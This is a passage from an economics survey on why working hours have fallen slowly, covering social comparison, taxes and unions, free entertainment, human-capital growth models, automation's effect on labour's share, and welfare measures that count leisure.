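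*Keeping Up by Working More* (Obst, 2025) tested experimentally whether comparison with colleagues affects the choice between income and leisure. German university students chose on behalf of an imaginary future relative who worked 35 hours a week for €26,000 a year after tax. The relative could either earn €4,000 more a year or work five fewer hours a week. When the choice would move the relative above or below colleagues, 47% of the students took the money, compared with 36% when it applied to all the colleagues equally. The money became much more attractive when it was for clothes, but also when it was for education or a private pension. Since a pension is hard to show off, the students may have feared falling behind more than they wanted to display wealth. However, the choices were hypothetical, and fewer than half of the students chose the money even when rank was at stake.

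In a trial reported in *Keeping Up with the Jansens* (2024), van Rooij, Coibion and colleagues told some Dutch survey respondents what people like them earned. Workers who learned that their peers earned more than they had thought became more likely to be employed in the following months. But their spending changed little, which does not fit well with a theory in which people work to keep up their spending. Comparisons can also discourage work. Obst's review includes studies in which workers put in less effort or fewer hours after finding out that colleagues earned more, apparently because they thought it unfair.

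The welfare implications of social comparison are the opposite of Epstein and Kimball's. *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* (Langtry, 2023) presents a model in which stronger social comparisons by even a few people raise consumption and leave everyone worse off. A century of flat working hours could therefore reflect either improving jobs or wasted effort, and we cannot tell which from data on hours alone.

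### Goods that take time to enjoy

Competition for rank keeps goods valuable however many of them people have, but a shortage of time to use them makes additional goods less valuable. In 1965 Gary Becker argued that people produce enjoyment by combining goods with time, as when someone spends an evening at a concert. The full cost of the concert is the ticket plus the pay the person could have earned in that time. For someone on €20 an hour, a €20 ticket for a three-hour concert costs €80 in all, and so does a €60 meal that takes an hour. If the wage rises to €40, the concert costs €140 and the meal €100.

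If people could not change how they spent their free time, this shortage would eventually cap the goods they had any use for. Suppose someone has 100 hours a week to divide between work and enjoyment, and an hour of enjoyment uses exactly €20 of goods. More goods are useless without the time to enjoy them, and more time is useless without the goods. The best plan is to work just long enough to pay for the remaining free hours:

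| Hourly wage | Hours of work | Hours of enjoyment | Weekly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 50 | 50 | €1,000 |
| €40 | 33 | 67 | €1,333 |
| €80 | 20 | 80 | €1,600 |
| €380 | 5 | 95 | €1,900 |

This person can never use more than €2,000 of goods a week, however high the wage. Spending rises by a third the first time the wage doubles, and by less with each further doubling.

Actual working hours have fallen much more slowly than this. In the example, the first doubling of the wage cuts work by a third, whereas a ν of 0.2 implies a cut of 13%. To match that, the person would have to use about €31 of goods in each hour of enjoyment instead of €20. In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that people do respond to growth in roughly this way. As their working time becomes more valuable, they try to get more out of their free time too by using more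 goods in it. For example, they fly to a distant beach for a week instead of spending a month at a nearby lake. If spending per free hour rose as fast as the wage, the person in the example would keep working 50 hours however high the wage rose.

Becker and Linder thus explain why rich people might feel short of time even when they have as much of it as their grandparents. But their arguments alone are not enough to predict working hours, which also depend on how easily new products let people spend more per hour of free time. Many expensive things take up little free time. A safer car or a larger house takes no longer to enjoy than a cheaper one, and money saved for one's children takes no time. Washing machines save time, which is one reason women could take on more paid work without losing leisure.

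### Taxes, unions and law

The theories so far concern what people want, but governments also affect what an hour of work is worth. If a worker keeps only a fraction 1−τ of each extra euro, he stops adding hours where

(1−τ)·w·c^(−σ) = ψ·h^(1/θ)

The tax's effect on working hours depends on how the government uses the revenue. Suppose σ is 1. If the government spends the revenue on things that do nothing for the worker, the tax makes him poorer and makes work less rewarding. These two effects cancel, so his hours don't change. If it gives the revenue back as benefits, or as services he would otherwise have bought, he is no poorer but still gains less from each extra hour, so he works less. In this case, raising the tax rate from 40% to 60% cuts his hours by 13% if the labour elasticity θ is 0.5, and by 26% if θ is 3.

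*Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (Prescott, 2004) uses a growth model to apply this reasoning to the G7 countries. By then Americans worked 50% more than Germans, French and Italians, although in the early 1970s western Europeans had worked more. Prescott attributes most of the differences between countries and over time to effective tax rates on an extra hour's pay, except in Italy in the early 1970s. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Why Do Americans Work More Than Europeans?*, he says taxes explain "virtually all" of the gap and admits he had expected institutions to matter more.

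Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2005), in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe*, disagree. They point out that most studies of how workers respond to taxes find effects far too weak to produce such a gap. In the terms used above, they think θ is low. They also do not accept that Europeans have always valued leisure more, since Europeans worked more than Americans as late as the 1960s. They attribute most of the gap to labour regulations that unions in declining industries demanded under the slogan "work less, work all", hoping to share out the remaining jobs. A press summary of their argument, quoted by European Sources Online, notes that European unions were strongest in the 1970s, about when hours began to fall. The policies do not seem to have created jobs, but they did give workers more holidays. Alesina and colleagues report that the average American works 46.2 weeks a year and the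 average French person 40.

They suggest that a social multiplier amplified the regulations' direct effect: time off is more enjoyable when friends and family are off too, so each person's holiday gives others more reason to take one. *Work and Play in Europe and America* (The Big Questions, 2009) objects that absent colleagues also make work worse, since fewer people are left to help with a deadline. If anything, that should make everyone else keener to be away too, although it would reduce what they gain from everyone taking more time off.

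Gethin and Saez find that regulation and formal employment account for the apparent effect of taxes, which supports Alesina and colleagues, but the rival explanations are hard to separate. Prescott attributes nearly all of the gap in working hours between Europe and the United States to taxes, while Alesina and colleagues attribute most of it to regulation. Bowles and Park's figure would attribute 59% of the gap between Sweden and the United States to inequality. These shares add up to well over 100%. High taxes, strong unions and equal pay tend to occur in the same countries, so a comparison of a few rich nations can easily attribute the effect of one of these factors to another.

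These explanations may also depend on each other. In Oh, Park and Bowles's model, employers set the hours. Envy of the rich makes employees want to work longer, but the most profitable working week may be longer still. Employees then turn to unions or the law to shorten it. Hours can therefore fall because workers gain political power, because top incomes fall relative to other people's, or both. This would help explain why hours fell furthest in the decades when unions were growing, and why they have hardly moved since.

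### Free entertainment

Free entertainment has also been pulling people away from work. A century ago an evening's entertainment often cost money, but most people now carry an almost endless supply of it in their pockets. Rachel (2022), in *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*, studies products such as television and social media. Copying a programme for one more viewer costs practically nothing, and competitors can imitate these products, so their price falls to zero. Companies instead earn money by selling advertisers access to people's attention, so they invest in whatever will hold it for longer. By one survey estimate, some 4 billion people were spending more than two hours a day on social media in 2020.

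In the model people get satisfaction from

log c + M^ζ·(1−h)

where h is the share of their time that they work, M is the number of leisure products, and ζ measures how much a wider choice improves an hour of free time. The logarithm means that income and substitution effects cancel, so higher wages alone never change hours. People work until an hour's pay is worth as much as an hour of leisure, which makes h proportional to M^(−ζ). Rachel sets ζ at 0.33. If M grows by 1.2% a year, hours then fall by 0.4% a year, roughly the historical rate.

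The fall in hours reduces output directly, and it also slows the invention of everything else, because research takes people's time. In Rachel's model the long-run growth rate of technology is

(population growth + growth in hours per person)/(1−φ)

where φ measures how much existing ideas help people to find new ones. With φ at 0.5, population growth of 1% and constant hours, technology improves by 2% a year. If hours fall by 0.4% a year, it improves by only 1.2%. A single cut in the working week would not do this permanently, because growth depends on how fast total research time expands. A working week that keeps shrinking does. Consumption per person suffers twice, from slower invention and from shorter hours, and its growth drops from 2% to 0.8% a year.

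Rachel calculates that free leisure products could account for up to half of the post-war slowdown in productivity growth, or about 0.8 percentage points, although companies spend less than 1% of national output on making them. Such a small industry can have this large an effect because everyone can watch the same programme at once. Rachel calls the calculation illustrative, and it has serious weaknesses. Rachel derives the value of ζ from the decline in hours, so matching that decline doesn't test the model. The model also predicts a fall in the share of resources going into research, but that share has risen.

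The timing is an even bigger problem. Rachel's model starts the effect in 1950, when television was spreading, and keeps working hours constant before then. But hours had been falling since at least 1870, and Rachel cites an estimate that leisure technology explains only about 7% of the change in how Americans used their time between 1900 and 1950. If hours were already falling by 0.4% a year for other reasons, Rachel's formula gives the same 1.2% growth in technology before and after 1950, so there is no slowdown to attribute to television. Even so, steadily shrinking hours can slow invention as well as production, as long as invention needs human time.

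Better evidence comes from studies of which groups have taken more leisure and of the price of recreation. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020) finds that American men aged 21 to 30 have shifted their leisure towards video games and other recreational computing, and that since 2004 their working hours have fallen more than those of older men or of women. It concludes that better games and computers have made these men's free time more valuable. In *Cheap Thrills* (2023), Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel estimate that falling recreation prices can explain a large part of the decline in hours across rich countries. If so, either the income effect has been weaker than the long decline suggests, or the forces keeping people at work have been stronger.

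### The long hours of high earners

Veblen described the rich as a leisure class whose idleness was part of their rank. Today high earners often work the longest hours, though not in most of the countries that Bick and colleagues studied. In the United States the gap in leisure has widened, and Rachel cites studies showing that poorer households have gained more free time than richer ones.

Pleasant jobs could be part of the reason. Epstein and Kimball point out that firms competing for skilled people are likely to offer them interesting work and comfortable conditions as well as high pay, while low-paid workers tend to get neither. In their equation, a high J then offsets the low value a rich person places on another euro. Promotion also matters. Obst describes research on large American law firms, where partners judge young lawyers partly by the hours they bill. The lawyers work longer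 than they would choose at their current pay because they hope to become partners, though most never will.

Bowles and Park's model fits less well. Its richest group has nobody to copy, and in the example above it works 40 hours while the people below it work 48. Envy could keep high earners working long hours only if they compare themselves with someone even richer. Cheap entertainment may explain why lower earners have more leisure. Kopytov and colleagues calculate that the prices of recreation bought by different groups of Americans have diverged, and that this can account for much of the growth in leisure inequality.

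How much extra leisure slows the arrival of new ideas also depends on who works less. Rachel's model has a single kind of household, so when average hours fall by 0.4% a year, researchers' hours fall at the same rate. If highly educated people have kept working long weeks while others have cut back, research hours have fallen by less than the average, and the extra leisure has slowed new ideas less than it does in the model.

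## Produced capital, human capital and the hours spent learning

Leisure can displace study as well as research. People who take an hour off work lose that hour's output. If they take the hour from study instead, they bring less skill to all their later work, which in some growth models permanently slows the economy's growth.

### A second kind of capital

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, produced capital is the only stock that people can build up. Becker, Murphy and Tamura (1990) point out that neither Malthus nor the neoclassical economists paid much attention to human capital in explaining growth. Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker developed the concept of human capital in the early 1960s, and Lucas's *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988) made it an engine of growth.

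Lucas wanted to know why some countries grow so much faster than others. Solow's model attributes most growth to technology, but useful knowledge isn't confined to any one country, so technology can't easily explain why Korea outgrew its neighbours. Lucas argued that countries differ in what particular people there know, and that economists should therefore study people's decisions to learn.

Human capital is like a machine in that people give up something today to have more output later. But a firm can order a thousand machines at once, while each person has to spend their own time learning a skill. Workers can't sell their skill as they could a machine. They can only hire it out by the hour, and they have to be there when someone uses it. Heirs can inherit a factory but not a skill, which is lost when the person dies, so each generation has to learn again.

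### The Uzawa–Lucas model

Lucas adapted a model that Hirofumi Uzawa had published in 1965. With leisure included, each person's time divides into a share u for work, a share s for study and the rest for leisure. For N people with skill h, leaving out any effect of one person's skill on another's output, the model is

Y = K^α · (u·h·N)^(1−α)

growth rate of h = B·s

The first equation is the Cobb–Douglas function with technology held fixed. The second describes learning, where B is the rate at which skill would grow if people studied all the time, and s is the share of their time they spend studying. If B is 0.1 and people study for a fifth of their time, skill grows by 2% a year. On a balanced growth path, capital grows at the same rate as output, so output per person also grows by 2% a year without any new technology.

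Now suppose people want more leisure and take it from a quarter of their study time. They study for 15% of their time instead of 20%, and growth falls to 1.5% a year. They could have taken the same leisure from work. If they had been working for 40% of their time, they would then work for 35%, and output would be an eighth lower than otherwise, but it would still grow by 2%. Once capital has adjusted, the two choices compare as follows:

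| Extra leisure comes from | Growth per year | Output after 10 years, compared with no change | Output after 100 years, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2% | −12.5% | −12.5% |
| Study | 1.5% | −5% | −39% |

For the first 27 years, getting the free time by cutting study requires a smaller sacrifice than the alternative. After that it requires a larger one, and the difference keeps growing.

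Lucas distinguishes level effects, which change how much an economy produces, from growth effects, which change how fast its output grows. In Solow's model, saving has only a level effect, so a thrifty society ends up richer than an impatient one but doesn't grow faster. Lucas thought people often confused the two. For example, removing an inefficiency that costs 5% of output would add about half a percentage point to annual growth if the gain took ten years to arrive, and nothing after that.

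In the Uzawa–Lucas model, patience raises growth because patient people study more. With logarithmic utility, a constant population and no leisure, the growth rate is B, the rate at which human capital would grow if people studied full time, minus the rate at which people discount the future. If B is 10% a year and people discount the future at 8% a year, they study for a fifth of their time and the economy grows by 2% a year.

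### Whether skill can grow for ever

These results depend on the learning equation, which implies that a given amount of study always raises skill by the same percentage, however much people already know. Suppose instead that each further percentage gain is harder, so that skill grows at a rate of B·s divided by the square root of h. Once skill has quadrupled, the same study raises it at half the original percentage rate, and growth eventually fades toward zero. More study would then raise output without sustaining growth.

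Individual lives seem to fit this second version better, because people learn quickly when young, then more slowly, then hardly at all. Lucas replies that this could be because life is short. A sixty-year-old has fewer years left to use a new skill, so studying is less worthwhile even if it is no harder. He cites work by Sherwin Rosen showing that the simple learning equation is consistent with data on individual earnings.

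To extend the equation from one life to many generations, Lucas assumes that children start from a level of skill proportional to the one their elders reached. If people passed none of their skill on, a family's stock of it would stay constant however hard each member studied. Lucas concludes that building human capital is a social activity in a way that building machines is not. Years of schooling cannot grow for ever, but the assumption is plausible for knowledge that people write down and teach. Such knowledge, however, is close to what economists call technology in other models.

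American data do not settle the matter. Lucas used estimates that skill grew by 0.9% a year and output per person by about 1.4% between 1909 and 1957. He fits these figures with a B of 0.05 and people spending 18% of their non-leisure time studying. To explain why output grew faster than skill, he assumes that each person's skill also makes other people more productive. People ignore this benefit when deciding how long to study, so they study too little. With logarithmic utility, the best share of time to spend studying would have been 48%, and consumption per person would then have grown by 3.7% a year.

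But Lucas also shows that a version without this spillover fits about equally well. In that version, people spend 28% of their time learning, partly on the job, and have no reason to change. Solow's model, in which long-run growth comes only from technology, fits just as well. Less study could therefore slow growth a lot or only a little. If study affected nothing beyond the 0.3 percentage points a year that Jones credits to changes in the workforce, cutting it by a quarter would lower growth by less than 0.1 points. The true effect is probably larger, since the people who improve technology also have to study first.

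People also learn by working. Lucas thinks that learning on the job matters at least as much as schooling, and he builds a second model in which skill in making a product grows with the share of the workforce that makes it. If skill also grows with hours worked, shorter working weeks slow growth too, and the contrast in the table above disappears. But learning to make any one product soon brings diminishing returns, so this kind of growth needs a steady supply of new products to which people can apply what they learned from the old ones.

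### Two economies with the same tastes

The models discussed so far take the amount of leisure as given. *A Two-Sector Model of Endogenous Growth with Leisure* (Ladrón-de-Guevara, Ortigueira and Santos, 1999) adds leisure to the utility function of the Uzawa–Lucas model, so people choose how much to take. The utility functions belong to the King–Plosser–Rebelo class, so rising wages alone never change the working week. In this model, two economies with identical tastes and technology can settle permanently on different balanced growth paths.

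An earlier version of the paper, Ladrón-de-Guevara, Ortigueira and Santos (1995), gives a numerical example in which B is 0.23 and people discount the future at 5% a year. It has two paths that people might choose:

| | Path with more learning | Path with more leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 69.8% of time | 78.3% |
| Work | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Study | 8.7% | none |
| Growth per year | 2% | none |
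| Produced capital per unit of skill | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Consumption per unit of skill | 0.47 | 0.64 |

People work almost exactly the same hours on both paths, so the extra leisure comes entirely from studying less. If both economies started with the same skill, consumption would at first be about 35% higher in the one where people don't study, but the other would overtake it after about fifteen years.

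Each path sustains itself. Where people study, skill keeps growing, and they have to invest about a tenth of their output for the number of machines to keep up. Where nobody studies, the economy needs no new machines, because in this example machines never wear out, and people can consume everything they produce. That makes them feel richer relative to what an hour of work earns, so they want more free time, which leaves them no time for study.

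An economy's initial ratio of machines to skill determines which path it takes. If people have a lot of skill and few machines, an hour of leisure is expensive relative to what they consume, so they keep studying. If they have many machines for their level of skill, they can already live well and prefer leisure to study. A threshold separates the two cases. The effect of a small addition to the capital stock fades, and the economy returns to its old path, but a large enough addition could lead people in a growing economy to stop learning.

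Ladrón-de-Guevara and colleagues call the path without growth a poverty trap, although the model has no spillovers or market failures and each path is the best choice for people who start near it. The result requires a fairly high capital share, 35.5% in the example, and a curvature of utility around 1 or below, which they describe as not especially unrealistic. It also requires that newborn members of a household receive the average level of skill at no cost.

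The result depends above all on whether skill improves leisure. In the model, an educated person enjoys a free hour no more than an uneducated one, so skill adds nothing to leisure. Ortigueira studied the opposite case in 1994, with education improving leisure as much as work. Skill is then useful in every hour, so planning more free time no longer weakens the reason to study. In this case, the economy has only one balanced growth path, which it reaches from any starting point.

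Human capital probably improves leisure, but less than it improves work. Ladrón-de-Guevara and colleagues defend their assumption by citing sleep and time with family, which have improved more slowly than work has. But reading and music are more rewarding for people who have learned something about them, and almost any activity is more rewarding for someone in good health.

In *A two-sector model of endogenous growth with leisure externalities* (Azariadis, Chen and colleagues, 2013), one person's leisure affects how much others enjoy theirs. The model always has a single balanced growth path, but small differences in the taste for leisure still produce large differences in working hours and growth.

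### Machines multiply, but people do not

In Lucas's model, skill and machines can both grow without limit, and workers' share of income stays constant. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) argue in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* that this treats the two kinds of capital too much alike. An investor can own any number of machines, but a person can hold skill only in their own body, and each further improvement at the same job costs more. People can move to a better-paid occupation, but they may have to retrain, and there has to be enough demand for what they would make there.

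The model has no technical progress. Firms combine machines with tasks, and either people or robots (including digital services) can do each task. Workers' share of income falls towards zero because some households are patient enough to keep saving, so the stock of machines grows while the number of workers doesn't. Labour becomes scarce relative to machines, so wages rise relative to the cost of renting a machine. The price of robots can't keep rising with wages indefinitely, because robots can build more robots without human help. Firms in every industry that keeps growing therefore find it cheaper to use robots for more and more of the work.

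In a simple example from the paper, growth and workers' share of income depend on whether robots can build robots at a finite cost. A robot does ν times as much work as a person. If ν is a half or less, making robots entirely with robots is never profitable, so the economy stops growing and workers keep half of national income. If ν is above a half, robots can reproduce themselves at a finite cost, growth continues and workers' share shrinks towards zero. When ν is 1, a robot's services can never cost more than about 5.8 times the rent of a machine. Wages can't exceed that limit either, because employers would hire robots instead.

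Wages have a ceiling in this example because robots are equally good at everything. In the general model, wages can rise without limit while workers' share of income falls toward zero. This happens if there are always some jobs in which the last few people are very hard to replace, and if other workers can retrain for those jobs at a limited cost. Suppose that workers start with 60% of income, output grows by 3% a year, wages grow by 1% a year, and hours stay constant. After a century, wages are 2.7 times as high, and workers receive about 8% of income.

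Ray and Mookherjee examine what would prevent workers' share of income from falling to zero. Workers keep a share if building robots always requires people, or if people can go on improving at the same job without rising costs, as in Lucas's model. They also keep one if richer consumers shift their spending towards things that people still make, fast enough to stay ahead of automation. Even goods that always need a human, such as live music, may not be enough. These goods become very expensive as wages rise, and if buyers then spend a smaller part of their budget on them, workers' share still goes to zero.

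The last of these conditions is hard to judge because it depends on what people will want to buy when they are far richer than anyone is now. Technical progress doesn't stop workers' share from falling either, unless it favours people over machines. If inventors can improve human work, robots and machines equally easily, the share still falls.

Ray and Mookherjee assume that everyone works fixed hours, but their result also bears on leisure. In competitive markets, when everyone works 1% less, output falls by roughly 1% multiplied by labour's share of income. If that share is 60%, cutting working hours by a tenth lowers output by about 6%. If it is 8%, the same cut lowers output by less than 1%. The economy then loses little output when everyone takes more free time, but a worker who lives on wages alone still loses substantial income.

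### Muscles, minds and programs

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, argue that dividing inputs into capital and labour is itself part of the problem. Producing anything takes physical action and instructions for that action. They call whatever performs the action hardware, which covers human muscles as well as machines and computers. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, so it includes human thought as well as computer programs. Output requires both:

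Y = F(hardware, software)

hardware = ζ·N + K

software = A·(h·N + ψ·χ·K)

There are N people, each supplying ζ units of physical effort and h units of skill. K is produced capital, and χ is the part of it that consists of computers. ψ measures how good the programs are. A is the stock of knowledge, which both people and programs use. Hardware and software are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. But machines can substitute for physical effort within hardware, as programs can for human thought within software.

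The usual model, Y = F(K, A·h·N), is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the mental work, so ζ and χ are both zero. It describes an industrial economy well enough, but not one in which some capital can do mental work.

Growiec and colleagues distinguish mechanisation, in which machines replace muscle, from automation, in which programs replace thought. During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over physical work and made thinking scarcer, so wages and the rewards for schooling eventually rose. This shows that workers could move from physical to mental work. It doesn't show what happens when programs do the mental work as well, though people sometimes take it as evidence that new jobs will always appear. Models that treat labour as a single category miss this difference between physical and mental work. Those that treat capital as a single category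 group together a crane, which makes an engineer's skill more valuable, and a program that designs bridges, which may replace that skill.

The division also changes what limits growth. In an industrial economy, human thinking is scarce and growth depends on new knowledge. Growiec and colleagues assume that individual skill has a ceiling, because people can't redesign their brains and don't live forever. A program can run on every available computer almost as soon as one copy exists. If programs can do all necessary thinking, software grows along with K, and the supply of hardware, particularly compute, limits growth. Growiec and colleagues suggest that output might then double every two or three years, as computing power has. This figure is speculative, and the model assumes that energy and raw materials never run short.

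They also estimate how fast each input grew in the United States between 1968 and 2019:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Human physical work | 0.8% |
| Human thinking | 2.8% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% |
| Digital software | 4.8% |

Human capital contributed most to economic growth over these years, followed by digital software. The estimates are rough. The figures for thinking and for digital software include technological progress at an assumed 1.5% a year. The split between physical and mental work uses occupation descriptions from a single date, so it misses changes within each job.

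In this framework, the value of an hour of study depends on how much of the thinking people still do. If people do all the thinking, a 10% rise in everyone's skill raises software by 10%. If programs do nine tenths of it, the same rise in skill raises software by only 1%, and people who choose leisure over study give up very little output.

That calculation assumes that programs can replace people at every step. If they can't, human and digital thinking are complements, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes in a later version of the framework. Growiec says in *The Hardware-Software Framework* that they have been complements so far. If a computer can do the first step of a two-step job but only a person can do the second, faster computers leave more work waiting for the person, and the hours spent learning the second step become more valuable. Once a program can do that step too, extra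 skill is worth only as much as the computing it saves.

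## How much further wealth is worth when leisure counts

People who choose leisure over study or work have fewer goods later. Their loss depends on how much the extra goods would have added to their lives. The curvature of utility affects how far people cut their hours as wages rise, and it also determines how much they can still gain from growth.

### Utility with and without a ceiling

Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from €200,000 to €400,000 a year is worth as much as going from €20,000 to €40,000, and the total gain has no limit. With a curvature of 2, utility can take the form −1/c, where c is consumption, and no quantity of goods can raise it above zero. If consumption is 1 today, utility is −1. Doubling consumption raises utility to −½, which is half the gain that unlimited growth could bring, and the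 second doubling brings half of what remains. Utility has a ceiling at every curvature above 1. At 1.75, which fits the slow fall in working hours, each doubling closes 41% of the remaining gap.

Suppose that people today would value an extra day off each week as much as 25% more goods, and that they get utility from goods and from leisure separately. If consumption grows by 2% a year, each century of growth adds this much, as a multiple of what the weekly day off is worth:

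| | Logarithmic utility | Utility of −1/c |
|---|---|---|
| First century | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Second century | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| Third century | 8.9 | 0.08 |

With logarithmic utility, a century of growth is always worth far more than the day off. With utility of −1/c, people would rather have the day off than the second century of growth, even though that century raises consumption from 7 to 52 times today's level. Once they consume five times as much as today, no quantity of goods could compensate them for losing the day off.

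Whether leisure is worth a permanent loss of growth also depends on which of the two functions is used. Suppose the day off slows growth from 2% to 1.9% a year for ever, ignoring the output lost on the day itself. With logarithmic utility, the loss keeps increasing and exceeds the value of the day off after about 230 years. With −1/c, it never exceeds about a tenth of that value, because by the time the two paths are far apart, utility on both is close to its ceiling. The 25% is only an illustration, and a different figure would change the dates but not the pattern.

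### New kinds of goods

These calculations treat consumption as a single quantity that people can only have more of. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as people acquire more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Trammell concludes that new kinds of goods raise the ceiling.

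In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption c evenly over n kinds of goods. With a curvature of 2 for each kind, utility is

u = n·(1 − n/c)

and the ceiling is n. Start with n = 1 and c = 2, so that utility is 0.5. Doubling consumption of the existing goods raises it to 0.75, and unlimited consumption of them would raise it to 1. Doubling both consumption and the number of kinds also raises it to 1. In this example, one doubling that includes new products is worth as much as endless growth without them.

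Only products that do something new count towards n. A loaf twice the size of the old one gives people nothing they couldn't have had by buying two loaves. The preliminary slides *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. A cheap antibiotic would have been worth more to him than any quantity of the goods then on sale.

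New products could also explain why people seem to have two different curvatures. People behave as though extra wealth loses its value quickly when they choose between shares and safer bonds, but slowly when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. In Trammell's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption depends on consumption per kind of good. If consumption grows by 2% a year and the number of kinds by 1%, a curvature of 2 at any one time looks like a curvature of 1 over the years. Trammell notes that habits and comparison with other people could produce the same effect.

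Rapid growth in product variety would weaken the case for taking future gains as leisure. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that standard models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to substitute other things for consumption. Those other things presumably include free time. But new products can improve free time as well, and nobody knows how fast variety has grown or whether it will keep growing. The argument shows that satiation isn't inevitable, but it could still happen.

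### Ramsey's rule for saving

If more wealth will be valuable later, people have a reason to save now. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how much to save. He considered a community that lives for ever, with a constant population and constant tastes. It enjoys U(C) from consuming C and suffers V(L) from L hours of labour, so its net enjoyment is U(C) − V(L). Labour and capital together produce its income, and whatever it doesn't consume adds to its capital.

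Ramsey assumes that economic causes can raise enjoyment only up to some finite maximum, which he calls Bliss, or B. The community may reach Bliss or only approach it ever more closely. Either more capital eventually stops adding to income and leisure, or people have all the income and leisure they could want. Ramsey's rule for getting there is

saving × U′(C) = B − [U(C) − V(L)]

where U′(C) is the value of one more unit of consumption. In words, the amount saved each year, multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent, should equal the distance between present enjoyment and Bliss.

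Ramsey illustrates this with a family that has £500 a year. He assigns a utility of 3 to spending £200, 5 to spending £500 and 8 to spending £5,000, which is Bliss. Leaving changes in labour aside, the family should save about £300 and live on £200. At that level, spending an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of utility. Multiplying this by the £300 saved gives 5, the gap between the family's current utility of 3 and Bliss at 8.

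Keynes gave Ramsey a short argument for the rule. If the family spends one more pound this year, it saves £299 instead of £300, so it needs about 1/300 of a year longer to reach the same wealth, and everything after that is delayed equally. The family therefore spends 1/300 of a year at its present level instead of at Bliss, a loss of 5/300, or 1/60. Spending the pound is also worth 1/60, so the family gains nothing by it.

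Ramsey acknowledged that his rule called for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The main reason is that he gave future enjoyment the same weight as present enjoyment. Discounting it, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He also worked out what happens when people do discount. If they live on income from capital, the share of it they should save is

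(r − ρ)/(σ·r)

where r is the interest rate, ρ is the rate at which they discount future utility and σ is the curvature. With a curvature of 2 and no discounting, they save half, whatever the interest rate. With interest at 5% and discounting at 3%, they save a fifth.

Because Ramsey's model includes labour, this saving eventually buys free time as well as goods. On Ramsey's path, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls each year by the rate of interest, so an hour's pay becomes less attractive and people work less. If wages stay constant, interest is 4% and the labour elasticity θ is 0.5, hours fall by about 2% a year. Early generations therefore work longer and consume less than later ones.

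Ramsey left out several things that would change how much to save. New inventions could raise the level of Bliss, which is a reason to save more, but they could also make income easier to earn, which is a reason to save less. He thought the most serious omission was the chance that wars or earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. The rule also cannot work with logarithmic utility, because the distance to Bliss is then infinite.

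Ramsey's paper ends by considering families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. In the long run, the patient families own enough to enjoy Bliss, while the impatient ones live at subsistence level. A country can therefore save enough for everyone to live comfortably even though most of its people do not live comfortably.

### What Americans gained between 1929 and 1965

Ramsey's theory needs a measure of welfare that counts both goods and leisure, but national accounts leave leisure out. In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) built an early one, the Measure of Economic Welfare. They started from consumer spending, removed things people buy only because they have to, such as commuting, and left out defence and police for the same reason. They then added the value of housework, leisure and the services of durable goods and public buildings, and subtracted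 an estimate of the unpleasantness of city life. They also allowed for the investment that a growing economy needs, to find a level of consumption that could keep rising with technology.

Leisure was the largest item. In 1965, by their preferred method, it was worth $627 billion in 1958 prices, slightly more than the gross national product of $618 billion. The growth of the whole measure therefore depends heavily on how they compare an hour of leisure in 1929 with one in 1965.

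They value each hour of leisure at the wage the person could have earned. Money wages rose 4.65-fold over the period while consumer prices roughly doubled, so an hour's wage bought about 2.4 times as many goods in 1965 as at the start. If an hour of leisure is worth that wage, its value also rose about 2.4-fold. One could instead argue that an hour of daydreaming is the same in both years, so its value should stay constant.

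Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and has 60 hours of leisure. At a wage of 1 an hour, the week is worth 40 in goods and 60 in leisure, or 100 in total. If the wage doubles and the hours stay the same, the total rises to 140 when leisure is still valued at 1 an hour, but to 200 when leisure is valued at the new wage, even though the person has no more free time than before.

Nordhaus and Tobin calculated growth under different assumptions:

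| Measure, per person, 1929–1965 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Net national product | 1.7% |
| Welfare, with leisure and housework at a constant value | 0.5% |
| Welfare, with leisure at a constant value and housework rising with wages | 1.0% |
| Welfare, with leisure and housework both rising with wages | 2.3% |

They preferred the 1.0% version, because household appliances had clearly made housework more productive. They were less sure about leisure, since television, cars and boats may have made free time more enjoyable. They thought the percentage error could be about ten times as large in their estimate of leisure as in gross national product. Welfare grew in every version, but whether it grew faster or slower than output depends on an assumption about leisure that they could not test with their data.

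The curvature of utility helps explain the disagreement. When wages double, an hour of leisure trades for twice as many goods, partly because goods have become plentiful and each one matters less. That doesn't make the hour more enjoyable, but valuing all leisure at the rising wage counts this change in the exchange rate as an improvement in leisure.

### France and the United States

Economists can use a utility function to value leisure without choosing a price for it. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, how much they will work or when they will die. Jones and Klenow ask what fraction of American consumption would make life in the United States as good for this person as life in the other country. If the fraction is 80%, the other country's welfare is 80% of the American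 level.

Their utility function for each year of life is

u = ū + log c − (θ/2)·(share of time spent working)²

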